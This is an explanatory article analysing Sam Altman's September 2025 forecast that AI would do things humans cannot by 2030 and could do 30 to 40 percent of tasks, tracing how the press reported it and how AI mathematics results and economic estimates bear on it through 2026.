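# Sam Altman's September 2025 forecast of superintelligence by 2030

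## What Altman said in Berlin, and to whom

In late September 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the American AI company OpenAI, gave a television interview in Berlin to WELT, the German news channel and newspaper. He said he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no AI models that do things people cannot do. About a minute and a half later he said he could easily imagine AI doing 30 to 40 percent of the tasks in today's economy. News sites usually reported the two remarks side by side, but Altman gave a year only for the first. That remark is about what AI will be able to do, while the second is about how much of the world's work people will hand over to it.

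Altman has run OpenAI since 2019, apart from a brief removal in 2023. Microsoft has invested heavily in the company, which is based in San Francisco. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, started the global AI race when it launched in November 2022, according to the Oman Observer's *OpenAI and SAP partner on AI for German sector*. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was still OpenAI's newest model when Altman came to Berlin.

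People often use "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. OpenAI's charter defines it as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Fortune (2024) described it as AI that might go well past the human brain in weighing problems and reaching decisions. Neither term has an agreed test, so speakers can use them in very different ways, and in Berlin Altman used his own sense of "superintelligence".

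### The occasion and the date

Altman was in Berlin to accept the Axel Springer Award at Axel Springer's headquarters on 24 September 2025. The ceremony was streamed live on YouTube and on the BILD and WELT websites. Axel Springer, the Berlin media group that owns WELT, BILD, POLITICO and Business Insider, has given the award since 2016, with no prize money. Earlier recipients include Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. According to the media newsletter Status, the company describes the ceremony as a chance to engage powerful people in public and even challenge them, not as an endorsement. The company's announcement of Altman's award was warmer, honouring him for "entrepreneurial boldness and responsible use of AI technology".

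Altman was also in Berlin on business. On the day of the ceremony, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced "OpenAI for Germany", a plan to bring OpenAI's models to millions of public-sector employees from 2026, on a German cloud service that runs on Microsoft's technology (OpenAI, 2025). Altman met the German chancellor and several company heads on the same trip. In the interview, he said Germany was OpenAI's biggest market in Europe and its fifth biggest in the world.

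While talking about his meeting with the chancellor, Altman says that announcement was made "yesterday". The press release is dated 24 September, so the interview took place on Thursday 25 September, the day after the ceremony. Fortune published its first story about the interview on the 26th, which is consistent with that date.

### The interviewer

Jan Philipp Burgard, then editor-in-chief of Die Welt, interviewed Altman. He gave up that post in January 2026, according to Tani (2026), *Die Welt editor departed amid internal inquiry*. *Sam Altman predicts Artificial General Intelligence by 2030*, a TechSpot story by midian182, names Burgard correctly and adds that he was working on behalf of the Axel Springer Global Reporters Network. The group announced this network at the end of February 2025 to strengthen coverage across its titles, according to EuropaWire's *Axel Springer Newsroom*.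 The arrangement explains why the conversation appeared both as a German broadcast and as an English article in an American magazine.

The person who did not conduct this interview is Mathias Döpfner, Axel Springer's chief executive. The mix-up is understandable, because Döpfner talked to Altman repeatedly around the same dates:

- At the award ceremony on 24 September. The podcast *Sam Altman*, from shortly before the event, told listeners to expect a live interview by Döpfner that evening.
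- On stage at the WELT AI Summit, a two-day conference that Axel Springer hosted in Berlin that same week. The account in Business Insider's *I spent 2 days at Axel Springer's AI summit* (2025) has Altman on regulation, on fusion power and on small companies run by a single founder with ChatGPT. It has nothing about 2030.
- In the first full episode of Döpfner's own podcast, which Döpfner (2025), in *MD MEETS*, published on 1 October. The episode, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, covers AI in warfare, threats to democracy, journalism, whether humans should live forever, and Altman's dream of becoming a farmer once AI has taken his job.

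The podcast also covers superintelligence, so a quotation attributed to "Altman's conversation with Döpfner" may well be genuine. But the sentence about 2030 and the one about 30 to 40 percent, as the press repeated them, come from Burgard's interview.

### The exchange, in order

Burgard spoke mostly German and Altman answered in English. The questions below follow the edited English text in POLITICO Magazine's *When Sam Altman Predicts a ‘Superintelligence’ Might Arrive*, and Altman's answers follow the broadcast.

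After an opening question about what AI will never be able to replace in people, Burgard asked when there would be a superintelligence "smarter than humans in all respects", a demanding standard quite close to the usual definition. Altman did not give a date for it. He first said that GPT-5 was already smarter than he was "in many ways", and probably smarter than a lot of other people, but that it could not do many things humans do easily. He expected AI to keep doing some things incredibly well and struggling with others for a while, with people supplying the insight and creativity. He also expected progress to stay "extremely steep" and saw no sign of it slowing.

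Then he introduced his own standard. In "another couple of years", he said, it would become very plausible for AI to make "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own", and that would "start to feel like something we could properly call superintelligence". This standard is much weaker than the one Burgard had asked about. An AI that makes one kind of discovery beyond human reach could still fail at things a child can do, and Altman's account of GPT-5 a few sentences earlier suggests we should expect roughly that. He also hedged twice, saying only that the discoveries would become plausible and that the result would start to feel like superintelligence.

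Altman had not given a year, so Burgard asked for one. Altman replied that he had learned, over and over, that precise dates are difficult even when the general direction is clear. He offered an outer limit instead, saying he would be very surprised if by the end of the decade, "so, by 2030", there were no "extraordinarily capable" models that "do things that we ourselves cannot do".

Two details of this sentence get lost in retelling. First, the word "superintelligence" appears in Burgard's question but not in Altman's answer. A person could accept the whole answer and still think that an AI smarter than humans in all respects is decades away. (It is hard to say how much it would take to make the sentence true, since a pocket calculator already does things that we ourselves cannot.) Second, Altman would be surprised not to have seen such models by 2030, so that is the latest date he thought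 likely. His central guess looks more like 2027 or 2028, going by the "couple of years" in the previous answer.

He then made his nearest-term prediction of the day about AI's abilities. He said he would also be surprised if the rate of progress in 2026 were not similar to that of 2024 and 2025, and he expected that by the end of 2026 there would be models that would be "quite surprising" to anyone who had them in September 2025.

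Burgard then said that many experts believe whole occupations will disappear, from accountants to bank advisers, and asked what percentage of today's jobs would vanish in the foreseeable future. Altman again answered a somewhat different question. He expected a lot of change within 30 years, but said that jobs change all the time anyway, and recalled a statistic that about half of jobs turn over every 75 years even without AI. He thought the turnover would be faster now. Then he proposed counting tasks instead of jobs. A job is a bundle of tasks, such as checking an invoice, that one person is paid to do. Many jobs would change in content, he said, some would be entirely new, and "many existing jobs will entirely go away". He was more interested in the share of everyone's daily tasks that AI would do. He could "easily imagine a world" in which AI does "30, 40% of the tasks that happen in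 the economy today", and he placed that world "in the not very distant future".

Burgard asked for a percentage of jobs, but Altman gave a percentage of tasks, which he presented as something he could imagine, with no year attached. Readers who know only the reassuring half of his answer tend to miss that he also said many jobs would disappear.

The remaining ten minutes or so covered what Altman's son should learn, whether a superintelligence might treat people the way people treat ants, OpenAI's non-profit status, European regulation, German electricity prices, a planned OpenAI device, Donald Trump, and whether Altman asks ChatGPT for relationship advice. In the question about ants, Burgard asked about superintelligence, but Altman answered about AGI without remarking on the change.

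### How the published versions differ

Altman's remarks have no single authoritative text. The broadcast is the fullest version, but the transcripts of it that circulate online are machine-made and garble names. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher whom Burgard quoted on ants, appears as "Elisa Jutkowski", OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as "Ilyas Jutskowar", and Altman, in one place, as "Sam Ortman". One transcript also omits the words that contain the year 2030. The other includes them, as do POLITICO Magazine and Fortune, so there is no doubt that Altman said them. Still, neither transcript is reliable enough to support an argument that depends on a single word.

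The English text credited to POLITICO Magazine is easier to read, but a note at the top says it was shortened. It circulates as a repost on a personal blog, and searches have not found the original page, so the blogger might have made some of the cuts. The text omits the opening question and the questions about OpenAI's device and Germany's place in the AI race. The most serious omission is Altman's prediction about 2026, because anyone relying on this text alone will think he offered nothing that could be checked before the end of the decade.

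Fortune published the story twice. The first version, from 26 September 2025, credits Die Welt and includes parts of the interview that POLITICO's text lacks. The second appeared on 21 June 2026 under the same headline and at the same web address. In this version, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) added that the interview dated from "late 2025" and noted at the foot that a version had run before. Fortune also changed "2026" to "this year", but left a September 2025 event at a Texas data centre as happening "this week". A reader who starts partway through could easily mistake nine-month-old remarks for new ones.

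| Passage | Broadcast | POLITICO Magazine | Fortune, September 2025 | Quiroz-Gutierrez, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening question | Yes | No | Part of the answer | Part of the answer |
| GPT-5 smarter than Altman | "In many ways" | "In many ways" | Yes, without the qualifier | No |
| Very surprised if not by 2030 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in slightly different word order | Same as September |
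| Surprising models in 2026 | By the end of 2026 | No | "As soon as 2026" | "As soon as this year" |
| 30 to 40 percent of tasks | Yes, no year | Yes, no year | Yes, no year | Yes, no year |

The quotations of Altman differ only slightly, but the text around them misrepresents what he said. Fortune wrote in its headline that Altman thinks AI will "surpass human intelligence by 2030", which combines Burgard's question with Altman's date. On TechSpot, midian182 went further, writing that a superintelligent AI "will emerge before the end of the decade" and explaining AGI as AI "vastly smarter than humans", which is the definition of superintelligence. The quotation that follows is accurate but supports neither statement.

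### Axel Springer's ties to OpenAI

Axel Springer, which gave Altman his award and employed his interviewer, also does business with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023), dated 13 December, set out the deal. ChatGPT shows users summaries of articles from POLITICO, Business Insider, BILD and WELT, including paywalled articles, with links to the originals. OpenAI may use the group's journalism to train its models. The partnership also supports Axel Springer's own AI ventures that build on OpenAI's technology. According to Confino's *Sam Altman’s OpenAI agrees to pay German media giant Axel Springer* (2023), OpenAI pays for the content under a non-exclusive licence, and the companies did not disclose the sum.

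The coverage did not always disclose this. The POLITICO Magazine text mentions the award and the reporters' network, but not the licence. Business Insider's piece on the summit disclosed that Axel Springer and Döpfner own the publication, but did not mention OpenAI's payments.

The licence did make the interview soft in places. Burgard opened by calling Altman a genius. But he also confronted him with Yudkowsky's warning, and with the charge that Altman had turned a non-profit meant to study the risks of AI into a commercial company and neglected safety along the way. Burgard didn't follow up on the two answers that became news. He let Altman replace "smarter than humans in all respects" with a much easier standard, and he never asked when AI would be doing 30 to 40 percent of the tasks. The licence might have something to do with that, but so might the lack of time, since he got through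 seventeen questions in fifteen minutes.

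## The claim that AI will do what humans cannot by 2030

In about a minute of the WELT interview, Altman made three predictions about what AI would be able to do. Headlines merged them into one claim about superintelligence by 2030, but they have different deadlines, and any of them could fail while the others came true. Altman did not say how anyone should check them. A fair test for each might look like this:

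| Prediction | Deadline | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes "very plausible" for AI to make discoveries that humans cannot make on their own | "Another couple of years", so about autumn 2027 | AI produces a result that experts had long tried and failed to reach | AI produces only results that a specialist could have had for a few weeks' work |
| Models "do things that we ourselves cannot do" | "By the end of this decade", "by 2030" | AI does intellectual work that is beyond the best human experts | Experts can still match AI, given time, in everything that matters |
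| 2026 matches the pace of 2024 and 2025 and ends with "quite surprising" models | End of 2026 | Test scores rise about as fast as before, and models do things that informed people in 2025 thought unlikely | Progress clearly slows, or models do roughly what people expected |

Altman's wording makes his prediction about discoveries almost impossible to prove wrong, so it needs a stricter test. He calls such discoveries very plausible, which could be true even if none happen. The phrase "on their own" refers to the humans, not the AI, so a proof that a mathematician reaches by steering an AI arguably counts if she couldn't have found it without the AI.

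In the transcript on Dailymotion, Altman expects models in 2026 that would be surprising "if we had them today". Whether he is right depends on what people expected in September 2025. Forecasts they wrote down at the time are better evidence of that than what they now remember expecting.

### What "cannot" could mean

Whether the 2030 prediction comes true depends almost entirely on how it is read. On the weakest reading, which a pocket calculator satisfies, it came true decades ago. Altman's phrase "extraordinarily capable" presumably rules that reading out, though he didn't say capable of what. On the strongest reading, Burgard's "smarter than humans in all respects", the prediction would be false if people still beat AI at a single ordinary task. Altman can hardly have meant that, since he had just said he expected AI's abilities to stay uneven for a while.

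The intermediate reading is the one worth arguing about: AI will do intellectual work that the best experts cannot do, even with plenty of time. But it is hard to prove that any particular result meets this standard. When AI solves an open problem, experts might still have been able to solve it with more time.

Human mathematicians would probably have solved many of today's open problems eventually without AI. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* looked at notable conjectures listed on Wikipedia and estimated that half of them are resolved within about 100 years, or a chance of roughly 0.7 percent a year for each. Some problems are open mainly because few people have tried them. Quanta Magazine (2026) described a list of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, on which 111 entries changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025.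 Some of those had been solved years earlier.

(One could reply that a result people would have reached in 2120 is, for anyone alive now, a result people cannot reach. I.e., speed can turn into ability. That seems right for practical purposes, but it isn't what most listeners would take "cannot" to mean.)

Altman's confidence is also hard to pin down. "I'd be very surprised" implies that he thought failure unlikely, but one speaker might use those words when 85 percent confident and another when 99 percent confident. Forecasters who give numbers can build a track record. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). A 90 percent forecast that comes true scores 0.01, and one that fails scores 0.81. Altman gave no number, so nobody can score his forecast this way, and if 2030 passes without such models,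 that would not strictly contradict what he said.

### The test Altman proposed to David Deutsch

The day before the interview, Altman discussed a much more specific test. At the award event at Axel Springer's headquarters, Döpfner asked him about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity* by the British physicist David Deutsch. Döpfner then surprised him by bringing Deutsch in live from Oxford, according to Telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*. Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, has long argued that general intelligence is about creating explanations.

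Altman asked David Deutsch to imagine a future model, "GPT-8", that figured out quantum gravity. Physicists have sought a theory of quantum gravity for about a century, because their best account of gravity doesn't fit with quantum theory, which covers the other forces. The imagined model could also explain how it did this, which problems it had been thinking about and why it chose that one. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it* has the fuller wording, including Altman's stipulation that the result would still look like ordinary language-model output. Asked whether this would convince him that the model was true AGI, Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," as quoted in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

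Windows Central objected that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at a wide range of other things. This is fair if AGI means breadth, but Deutsch is concerned with a system's story, as he explained in a later comment in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your*. In his view, no software-style test can establish that a system is an AGI. He says we know that people are general intelligences from their stories, and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and less about acting on them. Science likewise starts with someone seeing a problem. He still regards the GPT-8 case as convincing evidence because the model in it has a story of that kind.

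This makes the Deutsch test harder than anything Altman predicted in the interview. A model that solved quantum gravity because a physicist asked it to would easily satisfy the 2030 prediction, but it would not have done the part that Deutsch thinks matters most.

### Who expected it sooner, and who doubted it

Few prominent experts replied to the WELT interview. Deutsch came closest to doing so, but he was answering a different question. Most of the apparent reactions in the press are older or unrelated statements that journalists quoted alongside Altman's.

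Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that rival AI billionaires expected AI to surpass human intelligence even sooner. This is accurate for Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who expected AI to beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027. But his prediction was also much bigger than Altman's. "Almost everything" is close to Burgard's standard, so Amodei and Altman differ less about the speed of progress than the two dates suggest. For Elon Musk, the article cites an undated remark that money will stop being relevant "at some point in the future". In April 2024, however, Musk told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025, or within two years.

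The best-known doubters of late 2025 addressed different claims. Three weeks before the interview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in the New York Times that GPT-5 was a disappointment and that making language models bigger would not lead to superintelligence. Three weeks after it, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's co-founders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. By AGI he meant an AI you could employ like a colleague, and he thought current systems lacked several abilities this requires, such as being able to keep learning on the job. Karpathy's argument is consistent with Altman's sentence about 2030, which doesn't mention AGI.

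Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, that AI's mathematical abilities could stay "jagged" for a long time, meaning strong in some areas and weak in others. Altman had said much the same about AI in general.

In October 2025, bettors in a small online market, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, put the chance of AI doing so at about 18 percent before 2027 and 47 percent before 2030. Small markets are noisy, so the exact figures don't mean much, but they show that people who followed the subject closely enough to bet on it thought a major result in 2026 was unlikely.

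### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

The results started early in the year with a few Erdős problems and became far more important within months. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry claim open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. One afternoon in July, an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem dating from 1939. Other people had verified the result by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

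On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that only hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted related results with Levent Alpöge, building on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. OpenAI was the first to announce a solution, but because people were already working on related results, it is difficult to establish that humans could not have solved the problem.

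Then came a single release on 6 October with results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through it:

- OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it reported results on roughly 9 percent of them.
- It counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, and another 27 percent as solved in special cases.
- 42 percent came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.
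- OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs within days and repaired fourteen, which the three authors consider normal for frontier mathematics.
- Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000.

More than 90 percent of the problems remained unsolved, but humans had solved none of them. The result fits Litt's description of uneven ability.

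The most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a very tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a known estimate. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model, Claude, and published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explained how volunteers had checked it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Two separate tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and found them identical. Several proof-checking programs then accepted the argument, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

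MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of how he and Claude worked on the proof. Alpöge, who had been drawn to the problem since his student days, guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof was therefore a joint effort, which is consistent with Altman's phrase "on their own", since mathematicians working without AI had by then failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years.

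Four days later OpenAI released a proof about matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing. The proof concerns how the number of arithmetic steps grows with the size of the matrices. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), OpenAI's 111-page paper puts it at exactly 9/4. For matrices with 10,000 rows, and ignoring constant factors (which can be enormous), this means about a billion steps instead of the schoolbook method's trillion. OpenAI had found the faster method in October. The November paper adds the argument that no method can have a lower exponent, and a computer has checked part of the proof.

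*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives the most useful overall count. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The estimate from AI Impacts implies that fewer than one problem per hundred is resolved each year, which agrees well with djbinder's older data. The count includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance, so it does not measure what AI did alone.

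djbinder also checked a common suspicion, that AI is mostly good at finding counterexamples, where a single odd case is enough to refute a conjecture. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21 percent, in OpenAI's October release.

### Whether solving a problem counts as a discovery

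On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. Tao (2026) posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and more than 7,000 people signed it within a week. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but object that solving problems was never the goal. Liu (2026), in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, reports their argument that a solution used to be a sign that someone had found a new idea, which colleagues would then discuss and simplify until it could go into a textbook. They argue that if companies produce true-or-false verdicts at speed, a verdict will no longer be a sign of a new idea, and students will lose the exercise that would have taught them to think.

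The Riemann proof is the strongest example in support of this objection. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they mostly don't know why. Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

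Other results have been easier to understand. The October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts had worked through it within two weeks, Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Shpilka (2026) explained the faster matrix multiplication method that month in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that their objections "will not age well". He pointed out that some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, are already too long for any one person to take in. Nguyen works for a company that builds these systems, so he is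 hardly neutral, but the example is a good one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a middle position in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He knew of no direct practical use for the October results, but had no doubt that some would follow once people understood the ideas.

The medallists are right about what mathematics is for, and I think most of their critics would agree. But Altman predicted discoveries and did not mention understanding.

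 The date and wording of his forecast don't depend on whether anyone can explain the proofs.

### How the predictions stand in December 2026

The prediction about 2026 has come true. Epoch AI combines many AI tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its 11 November newsletter, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and ahead of the earlier trend. The trend line covers parts of three years, so it doesn't show the rate for each year separately, but a slowdown in 2026 would have left the newest models below the line.

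"Similar" seems to understate the progress in mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, models struggled with high-school mathematics in mid-2024 but were solving problems written for top experts by the end of 2025. A year later, they were helping to settle questions that no expert had answered.

"Quite surprising" was also an understatement. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had considered the quasi-Riemann result "complete science fiction". The market's 18 percent shows that such doubts were common beforehand. Altman deserves some credit for his forecast, although he had an advantage over outsiders. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that he had spoken of OpenAI models more advanced than GPT-5 that the company lacked the infrastructure to release.

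The prediction about discoveries has also come true, about a year early, if mathematics counts as science. Experts had been trying without success to prove the Riemann hypothesis since before anyone alive today was born. But mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI, because a computer can check a proof within a day. A theory of quantum gravity would need experiments, and these results provide little evidence about how soon AI could produce one.

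Whether the claim comes true by 2030 depends on what "cannot" means. Models already meet it if it means solving problems that the best experts had worked on for generations without success. But no list of solved problems can show that people could never have solved them. Roman Sauer, another mathematician who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, found that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems used a technique from his own papers. He was stunned by this and called the solutions deeply creative, but his finding also means that people already had one of the main techniques behind them.

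Burgard's standard remains unmet. For example, AI still falls short of human professionals on most freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Deutsch's standard also appears unmet in the published results, since Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. In June 2026, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told The Washington Post (2026) that models lacked "broader agendas" and didn't understand why they were working on a problem.

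The matrix multiplication paper contains a possible exception. On the way to its main theorem, OpenAI's model proved a result nobody had asked for, about checking whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this answered a question open since the 1970s, and that OpenAI didn't notice until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. The model had found a problem worth solving, but only as a step towards a goal that people had set, and Deutsch would presumably want to know why the model pursued that goal.

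## The claim that AI could do 30 to 40 percent of tasks

Altman's claim about tasks is looser than his statements about 2030. He said he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30 to 40 percent of today's tasks, which commits him to less than "I'd be very surprised" did, because people can easily imagine things they don't expect. He dated it only to "the not very distant future" and didn't explain how he got the number.

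Altman's wording does narrow the claim in two ways. In the transcript on Dailymotion, he refers to tasks that "happen in the economy today", so work that nobody was doing in September 2025 doesn't count. He also says the tasks "get done by AI", so it would not be enough for AI to be able to do 40 percent of them if few people used it.

### How it became 40 percent of jobs by 2030

Several news sites changed "tasks" to "jobs", added a 2030 deadline, or did both. Nigam's *AI could replace 40 per cent of jobs* refers to jobs in the headline but to "30 per cent to 40 per cent of tasks" in the text. Oneindia's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could Replace 40% of Jobs* has the same mismatch, and its text also gives the tasks a deadline of 2030. Storyboard18's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says AI could replace 40% of human tasks* (2025) kept "tasks" and included Altman's advice to count tasks instead of jobs, but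 added "by 2030" to the headline.

The year 2030 comes from Altman's earlier answer about what models will be able to do. Changing "tasks" to "jobs" is the worse mistake, because a reader of "40 percent of jobs by 2030" would reasonably expect mass unemployment within five years, which Altman didn't predict.

### What 40 percent of tasks would mean for jobs

Take ten workers with identical jobs, each working 40 hours a week. Suppose AI can do 40 percent of the tasks in each job, for free and without anyone checking the results. Of the 400 hours of work a week, 240 are left for people, which is enough for six full-time jobs. How many people keep their jobs depends on whether the employer can regroup the remaining tasks, and on how much customers buy:

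| Can the employer regroup the tasks? | Customers buy | Jobs left |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The same amount | 6 |
| No (say, each worker runs a separate branch) | The same amount | 10, each with 16 hours a week freed |
| Yes | Two-thirds more | 10 |
| Yes | Twice as much | 12 |

So the same 40 percent can mean four jobs lost, none lost, or two gained. (Checking the AI's work shrinks the effect. If it takes a quarter of the time the task used to take, AI saves 30 percent of the hours instead of 40.)

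Demand has not always grown enough to preserve jobs when workers became more productive, though sometimes it has. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) cite farming, which fell from 40 percent of American employment at the start of the twentieth century to less than 2 percent today. Machines made farmers much more productive, but people only need so much food. The three economists expect health care and education jobs to hold up better, because people want to live longer and learn more as they get richer.

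"40 percent of tasks" is ambiguous too, because Altman didn't specify how he measured the share. If a firm's work consists of ten kinds of task and AI takes over four of them, that's 40 percent by kind. But if those four take up 20 of every 100 hours worked, the share by time is only 20 percent. And if junior staff did them for $20 an hour, while the rest of the work costs $60 an hour, the share by wages is less than 8 percent.

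### The statistic about 75 years

Two weeks before he gave Burgard his statistic about jobs turning over, Altman gave the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson a version with a caveat that he left out in Berlin. In the transcript on The Singju Post, Altman says someone recently told him that about half of jobs "significantly change" every 75 years, though they may not disappear, and adds that he has no idea whether this is true. He expected AI to compress much of that change into a short period, but the long-run rate to stay close to the historical one.

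Altman has not named a source, but a good candidate is the estimate by Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, that roughly 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its index since 1940. That is a little over half in 78 years, so both numbers fit. A simpler version of the finding also circulates, and Altman could easily have heard it from someone. For example, Fortune (2026) covered a Bank of America report arguing that 60 percent of today's American jobs didn't exist in 1940.

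If this is the source, it supports him only in part. The Census Bureau keeps a list of tens of thousands of job titles, which its staff use to classify the jobs people write on their forms. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the list to find new titles. The Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that if half the titles in an occupation were new, half its workers held new ones.

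This method can show new kinds of jobs appearing but not old ones disappearing, because the Bureau doesn't systematically remove obsolete titles. A growing workforce can also add new kinds of jobs without losing any old ones. If an economy grows from 40 jobs to 100 and all the added jobs are of new kinds, 60 percent of its jobs are new, but nobody has been replaced. American employment roughly tripled over the period, so this matters a lot. Some of the new titles also describe work that people already did. "Sommelier" entered the list in 2010, but restaurants had employed sommeliers long before.

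Jobs also haven't changed at a steady rate that could be called a half-life. Deming and colleagues measured how much each occupation's share of employment changed per decade and added up the changes. The total was highest between 1940 and 1970, and from 1990 to 2017 it was the lowest since 1880.

Another finding from the same research is less favorable to Altman. Autor and colleagues used patents to separate technologies that improve what workers produce from those that take over workers' tasks. Technologies that improved workers' output led to new kinds of work and more employment in the occupations affected, while those that took over tasks reduced employment and led to no new kinds of work. AI can do both, but the forecast that it will do 30 to 40 percent of today's tasks is about taking over tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo had already found in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) that automation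 was displacing American workers faster than in earlier decades, while new tasks were bringing fewer of them back.

### Acemoglu's estimate of 5 percent

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won the Nobel prize in 2024, has a much lower number than Altman, and he shows how he got it. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates how many tasks AI will profitably take over or speed up within ten years:

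1. AI could do or substantially help with about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic value. Acemoglu based this on a 2023 study of what language models could do.
2. Employers would find it worth the cost in about 23 percent of those. This figure comes from research on computer vision, meaning AI that interprets images. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. In those tasks, AI lowers labour costs by about 27 percent, going by early experiments with chatbots. Labour is only part of the cost of production, so total costs fall by about 15 percent.
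4. 4.6 percent times 15 percent is about 0.7 percent. That is the gain in total factor productivity (what an economy gets out of a given amount of labour and capital) over the whole decade. Acemoglu lowers it to about 0.55 percent, because he expects smaller savings on harder tasks.

Acemoglu's 5 percent and Altman's 30 to 40 percent don't measure quite the same thing. Acemoglu weights tasks by value and looks only ten years ahead. The imaginary firm above, where AI does 40 percent of the tasks by kind and 8 percent by wages, would nearly fit both figures. Still, the difference in units probably can't explain the whole gap. To get 30 percent from Acemoglu's first two steps, you would have to assume, for example, that AI can help with 60 percent of tasks and is worth the cost in half of them.

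The formula is fairly uncontroversial, and most of the disagreement is about its inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in the same year. Their median estimate was about 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's. The definition of exposure to AI also matters. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which also follows Acemoglu's approach, counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

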